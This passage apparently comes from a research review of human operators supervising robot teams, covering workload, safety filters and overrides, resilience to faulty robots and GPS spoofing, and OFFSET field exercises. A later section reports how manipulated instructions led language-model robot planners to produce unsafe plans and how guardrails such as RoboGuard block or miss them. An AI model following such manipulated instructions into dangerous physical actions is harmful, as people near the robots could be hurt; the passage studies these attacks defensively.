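Automation also seems to have made people less observant. Operators using automated routes failed 70 times per session to mark a victim that appeared in a robot's camera view, compared with 43 times under manual control. Their robots covered only 14 percent more ground, too little to explain 62 percent more misses. After selecting a robot, these operators took 31 seconds to mark a victim instead of 19, perhaps because they had not set the robot's route and had to work out where it was. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, likewise warn that automated path planning may weaken awareness even though it improves the score.

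To supervise much larger teams, operators have to command groups of robots instead of single robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the new fan-out model to group commands. These commands allowed larger teams but made it harder for operators to observe and direct any one robot.

### One shared queue or separate teams

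Two operators can each supervise their own robots or take requests from a common pool. Queueing theory predicts shorter waits with the pool, because one operator is never idle while robots wait for the other. In the earlier example, a robot waits 14 seconds on average when two operators have six robots each. If they share all twelve, the wait falls to about 10 seconds. But an operator who shares robots knows less about each one's situation. If every request then takes 13 seconds to handle instead of 10, the average wait in the pool rises to almost 20 seconds, and separate teams would be better.

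The pairs in Pittsburgh could choose how to share their robots. Eleven pairs controlled all 24 together, twelve divided them up, and seven had no clear strategy. Pairs with joint control found more victims but also missed more. However, eight of those eleven pairs had automated routes, compared with three of the twelve that divided their robots, and automation by itself increased both the victims found and the victims missed. Pairs with joint control still found more victims per area searched when the analysis accounted for automation, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Better teams may also have been more inclined to choose joint control.

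A designer can also manage the queue for the operator. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues) describes two experiments with robots that reported their own failures. In the first, 30 people supervised six robots with no alarms, with all alarms visible, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. Alarms made no difference to the number of victims found or to workload. The cumulative delay in noticing failures was 933 seconds with all alarms visible, 1,120 seconds with one alarm at a time, and 1,210 seconds with no alarms.

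In the second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots whose failures took different lengths of time to fix. One version of the software presented the quickest repair first, which in theory gets the most robots back to work. Again, the number of victims found did not differ between versions. Operators who could see all alarms missed 15 victims on average, those given the quickest repair first missed 13, and those given alarms in order of arrival missed 11. But the last group also marked more victims where there were none.

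*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) presents this second experiment as evidence that software can schedule a person's attention effectively, since the quickest-first version was statistically indistinguishable from the best on every measure except missed victims, where it came second. The paper on both experiments draws a weaker conclusion, because the theory had predicted that this version would be clearly better. It suggests that people switch tasks less efficiently when they cannot choose the next one. The data show no harm and little benefit from putting the quickest repair first.

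### When it pays to wait

Delay always hurts in the fan-out formulas, but it can help with a swarm, an effect called neglect benevolence that Kolling and colleagues describe. Suppose that robots in a file are 1 metre apart and start spreading out towards a gap of 11 metres, with each gap closing a tenth of its remaining difference per second. Just as they start, the operator decides on a gap of 5 metres instead. If the operator sends the new command at once, the robots slow down as they near the new target and take 37 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of it. If the operator waits, the old command brings them to 5 metres in just over 5 seconds, and the new command then holds them there.

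Timing commands well is harder over a slow link. If the delay is 2 seconds in each direction and an operator sends the command on seeing a gap of 5 metres, the gap has grown to 7 metres by the time the command arrives. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of such delays in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, using a simulated foraging task. Successful operators let the swarm settle before giving new commands, though they did so in different ways. A display that predicted the swarm's motion reduced the harm from the delay.

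*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people can learn the right moment to redirect a swarm. Participants redirected a swarm that was changing from one shape to another, and the researchers compared their timing with the mathematical optimum. Participants learned to come close to the optimum, and did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were reaching agreement. Software could also recommend the best moment to the operator, but it cannot calculate that moment when the next goal depends on something the robots have not yet found.

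### When the swarm changes size

Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed, although real robots break down and replacements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes affect the person watching in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 people online, 16 for a first study and 18 for a second. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into a clip, one drone vanished. The participant then named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7.

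The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. The second used swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with the result for an unchanged swarm of the same size. They expected workload to stay high after a decrease and to remain lower after a gradual increase than after an abrupt one. They also expected larger jumps to have larger effects.

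Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but the workload ratings depended on the direction of the change. A swarm that had just grown by two drones felt as easy as an unchanged swarm of the same size, or easier, while one that had just shrunk by two felt as hard or harder. Changes of four drones gave a similar but weaker pattern. With changes of eight, the difference in workload disappeared, but participants were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. In their comments, they described large increases as stressful and decreases as a relief.

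Hunt and colleagues interpret this as leftover workload after small decreases and a mental "reset" after large changes. They suggest adding robots a few at a time but removing many at once. The evidence for this advice is weak. They plot averages with standard errors but report no significance tests. They also count their third prediction as confirmed, although the workload ratings moved closer to the baseline as the jumps grew, the opposite of what they had predicted. The small-change results may come from the rating scale, because people who have just rated eight drones a 3 may choose something close to 3 for ten drones, whatever the real effort.

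The task was also much simpler than supervision, since participants gave no commands and software would normally detect a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments in which operators assign tasks and deal with new problems.

### Good scores and broken limits

None of these studies reports how often robots came too close together. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, an operator could break a boundary limit by letting a drone fly into a marked threat area. The researchers recorded this as time lost through poor awareness, along with harmless delays such as a drone circling for too long. Crandall and Cummings counted a robot as lost when it missed a deadline, whether or not it had hit anything. An operator could therefore get a high score with a team that repeatedly broke its safety limits.

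With a working safety filter, a neglected robot should stop or slow down before it hits another, so the operator's delay loses time instead of causing damage. But the filter can also create work for the operator. If deadlocks caused by the filter reduce the time a robot can run alone from 50 seconds to 30, fan-out drops from 6 to 4. The operator may also spend time trying to overcome the filter's corrections, which experiments on overridden commands address directly.

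Little can also be learned about a working day from short sessions with volunteers. The search experiments with pairs lasted 25 minutes after half an hour of training, and the sessions with robots in a maze lasted eight minutes. Professional operators would know their robots far better, but they might spend hours with nothing to do, and Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can reduce awareness as much as overload can. These experiments are therefore a poor basis for robotaxi staffing ratios, and workload measurements from the OFFSET field exercises are more relevant to large military swarms.

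## Experiments on operators whose commands are overridden for safety

When an operator steers a robot towards a limit and the safety filter holds it back, the operator sees it stop following the joystick. A motorised handle can also push back, so the operator feels the limit before the robot reaches it. Bernard tested such a handle with people controlling a team of simulated drones. Most other experiments on overridden commands involve one person and one machine.

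### How a force signals a limit

The force usually comes from the difference between two commands. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use this formula for a single drone:

F = k(u_safe − u)

Here u is the acceleration the operator's command calls for, u_safe is the nearest acceleration the safety barrier allows, and k sets the strength of the force. When the command is safe, the two accelerations are equal and the force is zero.

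If the drone approaches a limit at speed v with distance h left, the barrier requires it to brake at k₂v − k₁h or more. When this number is negative, the drone need not brake. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, if the operator holds the drone at a steady 1 metre a second, the force the operator feels begins 2 metres from the limit. It grows until, at the limit, it corresponds to braking at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres a second, the force begins 4 metres away, so the operator can feel the effect of speed as well as distance.

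Bernard's handle signals the limit that keeps the drones in contact with each other, with a force that grows as the team comes closer to splitting. When the operator pulls several drones with a virtual point, the handle averages their corrections. If two drones on opposite sides of the point both need to move inwards, their contributions cancel and the operator feels nothing, even though both are being corrected.

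### Twenty operators and a drone team

Bernard's 20 participants were 18 to 35 years old. Half had experience with force-feedback devices, and half with robot teams. In the first task, they flew one drone at a time to six targets, choosing a drone with the right sensor for each. In the second, they used the virtual point to bring two particular drones to each target. In the third, they steered the whole group's centre to clear fog from a map while avoiding areas marked in red. Everyone did each task once with the force and once without it, in varying order.

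| What the operator steered | Task result with the force | Rated effectiveness | Rated intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | Faster (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
| A point pulling several drones | No significant difference in time | Higher (p = 0.042) | No significant difference |
| The group's centre | More of the map cleared (p = 0.036) | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.012) |

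These results appear to favor force feedback, but turning on the force also removed some or all of the automatic correction to the drones the operator was steering. Bernard acknowledges that the extra freedom probably explains the faster times with one drone. To isolate the effect of the force, an experiment would have to apply the same correction in both conditions.

The table also contains nine comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. After a standard (Bonferroni) correction for nine tests, only the faster time with one drone remains significant. Bernard attributes that faster time to the extra freedom.

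Bernard reports no safety outcomes for either condition, such as how close the teams came to losing contact or how often drones entered the red areas. In a separate demonstration, eight drones stayed connected throughout a mission in which the operator switched between all three methods. Bernard also concludes that the force reduces mental load, but the questionnaires covered only effectiveness and intuitiveness.

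### When other robots hold the operator back

In a team, a limit can slow the operator's robot because of where another robot is. Vangasse and colleagues simulated a relay chain in which every drone had to stay in the next one's view, and the leader was slowed in this way for most of each run. A program standing in for the operator commanded the leader to fly at a constant 0.3 metres a second, so the strict limit on visibility determined how fast the team could go.

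Vangasse and colleagues compared their design, which enforces a strict visibility limit, with a version that treated visibility only as a soft goal. The drones arrived at about the same time with both versions. When the drones followed commands exactly, the worst breach of the visibility limit in a cluttered room was 2 centimetres with the strict limit and 40 centimetres without it. With real flight software, the strict version's worst breach grew to 8 centimetres because the drones did not follow their commands exactly.

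The design avoids some of the interference with the operator's commands. The soft constraint that keeps the chain moving acts only on the followers, so it never slows the leader. Designers can also make the followers do more of the collision avoidance, although these simulations split it equally. The simulations did not include human operators, who might back off, push harder or suspect a fault if they felt the leader slow down.

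In the guiding-vector-field design of Zhu and colleagues, the operator's influence shrinks smoothly from full strength at an outer boundary around an obstacle to zero at an inner one. In an experiment with real robots, the operator's path ran through barriers, and the robots left the path to go around them and then returned to it.

In another experiment, the operator drew the path with eye movements, chose a robot through a brain-computer interface and paused the team with a hand gesture. Software can misread such signals, so a filter might override a command that the operator never meant to give. These experiments were demonstrations, and Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of participants, any ratings or a comparison without the filter.

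### Small corrections or a last-moment override

Designers disagree about how a system should treat an operator who is heading for a safety limit. Many filters change the command as little as possible. The best evidence on this question comes from car racing rather than robot groups. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put 83 people in a racing simulator, in three groups. One group had a filter that made the smallest safe change to the driver's steering and pedals. Another had a filter that did nothing until the last moment at which it could still prevent a failure (leaving the track or hitting another car), and then took over completely. The third had no filter.

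The smallest-change filter intervened for 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-moment filter, but its changes were smaller. They averaged 0.184, compared with 0.305, on controls that each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the smallest-change filter felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of drivers without a filter. Drivers rated the last-moment filter significantly less predictable than having no filter. People therefore seem to mind a few large corrections more than many small ones.

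The smallest-change filter reduced failures to nearly zero, significantly fewer than without a filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and lap times were similar in all groups. Collisions with the other car, the closest equivalent to a separation limit between robots, were not significantly different between groups. Whenever either filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the correction, so drivers might react differently to corrections they cannot see.

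A small correction can still block a movement almost completely when safety requires it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an operator used a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets. The safety filter blocked a sharp upward pull that would have spilled them, but only slowed a side-to-side movement.

Filters are also useful when software blends its own suggestions with the operator's commands. If the operator steers an arm to the left of a post and the software steers it to the right, both commands are safe, but their average leads into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a barrier to the blended command. Ten people used a single simulated arm in virtual reality to move three cubes through clutter into a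 basket. They tried the barrier, a softer penalty for coming close to obstacles, and no obstacle avoidance, each with and without the software's suggestions.

Most set-ups had a success rate of about 80 percent. Collisions were lowest with the barrier and no suggestions. Adding suggestions without the barrier increased collisions, and adding the barrier reduced them again. The barrier did not stop every collision, because the software checks it in steps and approximates the arm's motion.

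Some participants preferred to have no help or obstacle avoidance at all, and the others preferred the suggestions and the barrier together. Guler and colleagues say that people reported greater safety and trust with the full system, but with only ten participants, no difference in ratings between any two set-ups was statistically significant. The preference for no assistance matters to anyone who plans to let operators switch the filter off.

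Operators may like an override for reasons other than safety. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), ten people steered a four-legged robot past obstacles, and none of the 50 trials ended in a collision. Shared control reduced the operators' effort, and nine of the ten preferred it for long periods such as an eight-hour day, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement in safety over full human control.

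Less effort does not necessarily mean more trust. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people who controlled a robot remotely. The robot's level of autonomy affected both their perceived mental load and their trust, but the two showed no clear interaction.

### Warning the operator first

A warning leaves the decision with the operator, who may have information that the software lacks. It also gives the operator time to change the command before the software overrides it. Zhang and Tron rely on the warning alone. Their filter only applies a force to the handle, and the operator's original command still drives the drone, so the limit is not enforced however strong the force is.

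Zhang and Tron aim to fit the warning force to the individual operator. The operator flies a session, replays it, and turns the force up or down at chosen moments. Software fills in the desired force between those moments, then adjusts the settings k₁ and k₂ for each kind of obstacle to match the operator's wishes as closely as possible. In one recorded simulator session, this cut the mean squared mismatch by 23 percent. But they measured the improvement on the same data they used to adjust the settings, so it does not show how well the settings would suit the next flight.

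Zhang and Tron then tried the method on a small real drone. The operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the new settings produced this pattern. The system therefore gave neither a warning nor a correction near the third obstacle. Zhang and Tron do not report whether personalised forces reduced collisions. This work also involves a single robot.

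A system can also warn the operator before it corrects the robot's course, as one of the set-ups for a wheeled humanoid did in *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2022). The force feedback that served as the warning started 25 percent further from an obstacle than the automatic correction, so that the operator would not feel it after the robot had already changed course.

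*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) tested cues that show the operator what the robot intends. Seven participants, including all three novices, preferred the force-feedback device, and five preferred an ordinary joystick.

### Letting a trained operator relax a limit

Sometimes a limit blocks the only sensible action. For example, a driverless car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a paper on commanding such cars remotely, raises the open problem of what happens if the operator orders the manoeuvre and the car crashes. If the operator instead directs the car into a wall, the paper expects the car to detect the wall and protect itself. On this view, an operator might relax a traffic rule but never a limit on physical contact.

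The opposing argument is that a limit operators can relax no longer protects against their mistakes. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that depends on the operator's choice. The operator selects one of two electrical switches as the target, and the filter keeps the robot's tool away from the other. In 12 rounds, an operator deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong switch until the filter stopped it. But if the operator selected the wrong switch as the target, the filter would presumably keep the tool away from the correct one. The car that encountered the school bus in Austin had a similar weakness, because it relied on the operator's answer about what the bus was doing.

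None of these experiments measures what happens when trained operators are allowed to relax an enforced limit. Bernard's first task comes closest, because an operator who pushed hard enough could overcome the force on the handle, but Bernard does not report how often anyone did so or whether the team lost contact.

### Risk-taking and unnoticed failures

Operators may take more risks when they know that a filter will block dangerous commands. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 such commands reduces violations a hundredfold, but only tenfold if operators respond by giving ten times as many. None of these studies measures this effect. Oh and colleagues had drivers finish with five minutes of driving without the filter, to look for over-reliance, and they warn that long use may keep drivers from developing their own skills. But that session does not measure how boldly people drive with the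 filter. All participants had been told that they might receive help, so comparing the groups cannot reveal what difference this knowledge makes. An experiment could test this by using the same filter for everyone and telling only half of the operators about it.

These studies also do not test whether operators notice that a filter has failed. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) simulates faults in a pilot's automatic assistance, including one that reverses its direction, and uses a filter to limit their effect. The pilot is a mathematical model, so the simulation cannot show when a person would notice the faults.

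The racing study gives some reason for concern. After ten minutes of driving, drivers who had no filter also rated the trustworthiness of the "AI Assistant", and their ratings were not significantly different from those of drivers who had the last-moment filter.

A force signal can also fail without any obvious sign, because when the handle does not push back, the command may be safe or the signal may be missing. Bernard's handle always pulls gently towards its centre, even with the limit signal switched off, so it would still seem to be working if that signal failed. Researchers could switch the signal off without warning in a simulator and time how long operators take to notice.

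## Tests with faulty robots, false position data and manipulated planners

The proofs behind safety filters assume that robots report accurate data and that commands come from a reliable source. A robot with a broken sensor violates the first assumption, as does a hijacked one. A planner violates the second if it issues a harmful command, whether by mistake or because someone manipulated its instructions. Researchers have developed defences for each case, but have tested most of them only in simulation.

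### Agreement despite false reports

Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a speed or a cruising height. Under the consensus law, they do this by averaging, so one false report can mislead the whole team. LeBlanc and colleagues proposed the usual defence, in which each robot discards the most extreme values its neighbours report and averages the rest with its own.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) describes how each robot filters the values it receives. The designer chooses F, the number of misbehaving robots that the team must tolerate. Each robot then sorts the values it receives and drops the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below it. If either side has fewer than F values, the robot drops all the values on that side.

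Suppose that F is 1 and a drone proposes a cruising height of 10 metres. Its five neighbours report 8, 9, 11, 12 and 60, of which the 60 is false. A plain average of all six values is 18.3 metres. The rule drops the highest and lowest reports, 60 and 8, and the remaining four values average 10.5, close to the honest average of 10. If the faulty neighbour reports 11.5 instead, the rule drops 12 and 8, and the result is 10.4. The rule keeps the false value because it lies between honest ones, so it does little harm. The protection fails if there are more than F false reports. With reports of 8, 9, 11, 60 and 60, one 60 remains and the result is 22.5.

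Discarding values can also prevent honest robots from agreeing. Suppose one group of five drones is at 10 metres and another group of five is at 20, and each drone is linked to everyone in its own group and to one drone in the other. Each drone receives only one value that differs from its own, discards it, and stays where it is. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a similar example to show that having many links does not guarantee agreement.

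Agreement depends on how the links between robots are spread. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots in it, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The two groups of drones do not meet this condition for any r above 1. If no robot has more than F misbehaving neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest robots will always agree. A robot with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group drops at most 2F values, so it always keeps at least one value from outside. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), the robots in some 2F-robust networks fail to agree.

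Checking this condition directly is impractical for a moving team, because eleven robots can form 86,526 pairs of groups and thirty can form about 100 trillion. Lee and Panagou therefore prove that a simpler condition is sufficient, namely that every honest robot has at least as many neighbours as half the team size, rounded down, plus F. With eleven robots and F at 2, that is seven neighbours. A barrier function keeps the number of neighbours within radio range from falling below this threshold, and the same filter keeps the robots apart.

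In simulations, eleven robots had orders to drive off in four directions, which would have disconnected the network. Two of them sent random values. The robots stopped spreading out in time, the other nine kept at least seven neighbours each and reached agreement, and none collided. When the two faulty robots also understated how well connected they were, the team moved closer together. When they overstated it, the team spread out further, but the other nine still kept enough links.

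In large teams, the simple condition requires each robot to have many neighbours, for example 52 in a team of 100. The proof also assumes that misbehaving robots send false data but drive normally, so it does not guarantee safety against a robot that ignores the filter and drives into its neighbour.

In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou (2024) tested a related design on eight small drones, four leaders and four followers, one of which sent random values. In three experiments, including one in a narrow space and one among obstacles, the honest followers all adopted the leaders' value. In simulations of two obstacle courses, teams with fixed links failed to get out within 50 seconds in 36 and 18 of 50 runs, while a team that could change its links as long as the network stayed robust needed less than 12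 seconds for each course. Lee and Panagou leave open whether the barrier function that combines network robustness and collision avoidance always allows a safe command.

### False satellite positions

A filter that keeps robots apart needs their positions, and drones outdoors usually get theirs from satellites. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found that a false position for one drone could cause a collision in 28 to 100 percent of simulated missions with 5 to 15 drones, depending on the team size, the control rule and the size of the error. Their software searched for the most harmful case, so these figures give the share of missions in which a false position could cause a collision, not the chance that a collision would happen.

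The two control rules that Yao and her co-authors tested weigh collision avoidance against goals such as staying in formation, and neither enforces separation as a limit. The drones that crashed had correct data on their own positions, so a filter that overruled the formation goal should have prevented many of these collisions, though it would not have protected the drone with the false position. The researchers recommend checking satellite readings against other sensors, especially in dense teams.

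One such check compares the drones' reported positions with the distances they measure between themselves by radio. If two drones are 20 metres apart and one reports a position 5 metres too far away, the distance computed from their reports is 25 metres, but the radio measurement is still 20. The check cannot detect an error that all the drones share, because every distance still matches. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, reproduced a detector of this type, which raised the alarm in only 1.7 percent of such cases.

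If all the drones' reported positions are off by the same distance in the same direction, the error does not affect separation between drones, because the filter still computes the right distances. But it undermines limits that depend on a map. If the reported positions are 10 metres off, a drone that appears to be just inside its geofence may be about 10 metres outside it.

Park and Yoo propose equipping some of the drones with an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Software works out the team's shape from the measured distances, then fits that shape to the drones with known positions. In 20 simulated runs with a satellite error of about 10 metres, this located the other drones with a median error of 0.39 metres. If two drones are each misplaced by that much towards each other, the filter needs an extra 0.8 metres of separation, and larger errors require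 more. With only three reference drones, the error for distant drones grew from 14.5 metres in a team of 16 to 37.2 metres in a team of 128. The method also fails if most of the references are wrong.

Other detectors only raise an alarm. One that Park and Yoo built compares satellite readings with a drone's motion sensors. It caught every simulated case but gave a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) describes a test that can reveal a false signal source nearby, but not where the drones really are. After an alarm, a drone needs another way to navigate, because it will drift if it tries to hover using false satellite data. No published study counts how often drones using these defences broke separation limits, so the benefit for separation can only be inferred from position errors.

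### Checking a language model's plan

A planner that uses a language model can produce a dangerous plan without outside interference. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but more than 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. Newer models have since replaced those tested. *CAPSafe* (2026) also found that several models identified over 91 percent of unsafe actions when these were presented one at a time, but still produced long plans that broke safety rules.

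*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks the finished plan in two stages before the robot moves. First, a language model separate from the planner reads general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, and turns them into precise constraints. If the map shows a person in region 2, "do not harm people" might become "never go to region 2". This model never receives the user's instructions, so nobody can manipulate it through them. Then ordinary software checks the plan against the constraints and replaces it if it breaks one.

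In simulation, manipulated instructions produced unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of trials without the RoboGuard guardrail and 2.3 percent with it. The rate with RoboGuard was 5.2 percent when the attacker could observe the guardrail's inner workings. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100 percent to zero over 35 harmful instructions, and all ten safe tasks still worked. Zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8 percent, and the 35 instructions were rewordings of only seven requests.

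RoboGuard's proof covers only the second stage, so it guarantees that the final plan satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) retested RoboGuard alongside another guardrail, SafePlan, and their own, RuleGraph. They used 70 purely harmful instructions and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless requests with a harmful one.

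| Guardrail | Unsafe plans, harmful instructions | Unsafe plans, mostly mixed instructions | Mostly mixed instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

RoboGuard's 5.7 percent is four plans out of 70, so the difference from the original 2.3 percent could be due to chance. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard could be traced to a faulty constraint. In one case, the instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open, and the model wrote a constraint that forbade switching the oven off.

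RoboGuard and SafePlan also handled few of the mixed instructions correctly, often because they rejected the harmless part along with the harmful one. RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, drops the unsafe ones, and plans for the rest. It makes a separate plan for each safety rule and merges these plans step by step. A separate model evaluates every version without access to the planner's justification. RuleGraph performed best of the three, but its developers ran the comparison, and zero failures in 97 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3 percent.

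*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) also reports no hazardous actions with a logic-based checker. But for a team of robots, a guardrail has to check the plans together. If a room has two exits and one robot parks in each, the robots block both exits, even though either plan on its own would leave a way out.

### What a rule check and a geometric filter can each catch

RoboGuard's constraints concern named actions and places, such as going to a region, while a geometric filter works with positions and speeds, regardless of the movement's purpose. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) added a geometric check after a language-model planner for several robots. At a stairwell, the language layer correctly identified drivable floor, but only the geometric check kept the robot from driving towards the descending stairs. Across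 all tests, the check withheld motion in 60.2 percent of control cycles, but this figure does not measure how many of the blocked movements would have caused harm.

| Unsafe act | Rule check on the plan | Geometric filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an emergency exit without touching anything | Catches it if a rule covers exits | Misses it |
| Leaving a knife within a child's reach | Catches it if the map shows the child | Misses it |
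| Two robots arriving at a crossing together | Catches it only if the plan includes timing | Catches it |
| Driving towards stairs that the plan treats as floor | Misses it | Catches it if sensors measure the drop |
| Approaching a person whom no sensor has detected | Misses it | Misses it |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the two checks complement each other. The last row shows that they also share a weakness. In a demonstration by Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard had no constraint about a person until the robot discovered that person and added them to its map.

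A geometric check can also help the planner correct its plans. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), the software checks several robots' planned paths and returns any conflicts to the language models, which revise the conflicting parts. This may prevent some deadlocks.

### Protecting the operator's link

Authentication lets a robot reject commands from unauthorized senders. The operator's station and the robot share a secret key, which the station uses to compute a short code from each message. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match. Each message also contains a counter, so the robot can reject a valid command that someone has recorded and sent again.

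A valid code shows where a command came from, but not whether it is safe. A mistaken command from the operator passes the check, and so does a command from an intruder who has taken over the operator's station. The robot therefore also needs limits on what any remote command can do, such as Tesla's speed cap on remote driving. These limits are best enforced on the robot itself. In Lee and Panagou's drone experiments, as in the Robotarium, a central computer ran the filter and sent the results by radio, so no later check would have caught a command that changed during transmission. Protecting the command link also doesn't protect position data, because civilian GPS signals carry no authentication.

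If the link fails, the robot has to detect the loss and carry out a fallback stored on board. If a robot drives at 1 metre a second, treats half a second of silence as a lost link, and then brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it travels another 1.5 metres after the last command. The safety limits must leave that much room. A drone can hover, land or fly home, but it can't rely on satellite navigation to get home if the satellite positions are false. The filter also has to stay on during the fallback, because ten drones returning to the same base will converge.

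Losing the links between robots is harder to handle. After 2 seconds without a message, a neighbour with a top speed of half a metre a second could be anywhere within 1 metre of its last reported position. If a robot has no sensors that can detect the neighbour, the filter has to add that metre to the required separation and keep increasing it until contact returns. In a crowded space, the robots soon have to stop.

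Designers can also try to keep the link from failing. Vangasse and colleagues use relay drones that move with the leader. They note that leading teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US robotics competition, instead dropped fixed radio relays behind them as they advanced. The drone simulations use line of sight as a proxy for radio contact and do not test interference or what the drones would do after losing the signal.

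## Field exercises: one commander and more than a hundred robots

Robots outdoors can misjudge their position or lose their radio link even when nobody is attacking them. Both happened in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested large mixed teams of drones and ground robots for use by small infantry units in towns. The programme began in 2017 and held six field experiments, the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Its target was up to 250 robots, according to *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (2023) by Walker, Hamell and colleagues.

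The exercises are five years old but remain the best documented large test of one person directing such a team. Military research has since continued in separate projects. In one, described in Seapower's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech*, the US Navy used a port-security exercise in August 2024 to test software that simulates how different uncrewed vehicles would work together. The software helps people plan missions, so it adds little to the evidence on how many robots one operator can supervise.

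Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system. At Fort Campbell they worked in a mock town of 43 buildings, measuring about 350 by 285 metres. Printed codes represented enemy fighters, explosives and clues to a hidden target. Some codes had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby robot. A neutralised drone flew back to the launch area, where a person revived it with a Bluetooth device. Many of the losses were therefore simulated, but the robots also had real accidents.

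### How a command reached the robots

The Raytheon team called its operator the swarm commander. The commander stood in a room with no view of the actual robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols marking the robots.

Before each mission, the team wrote a plan made up of plays, which the commander could start in stages. In a common play, four drones with forward-facing cameras inspected the sides of a building while a fifth looked down on the roof. The commander could also pick a play from a menu and point to a building. Software called the dispatcher then chose the nearest free robots with the right equipment, and each robot planned its own route. In Uncrewed Systems' *Helping operators track bigger swarms*, Julie Adams of Oregon State University describes the job as selecting a play and making minor adjustments. Sending 60 drones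 to inspect buildings takes twelve of these five-drone plays, or a single command if the plan already groups the plays.

Northrop Grumman's operator drew on a map with a mouse instead. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission that began with nine plays and 14 drawn areas, routes and other markings. These were enough to send out every available robot, with timers starting the different types a minute apart.

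### Safety distances smaller than the position errors

Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain how the Raytheon team kept its robots apart. Each drone had a safety distance of 1 metre, and each ground robot had one of 3 metres. Any two robots had to stay at least the sum of their safety distances apart, so two drones had to stay at least 2 metres apart. If a drone could not find a clear route, it hovered and kept searching.

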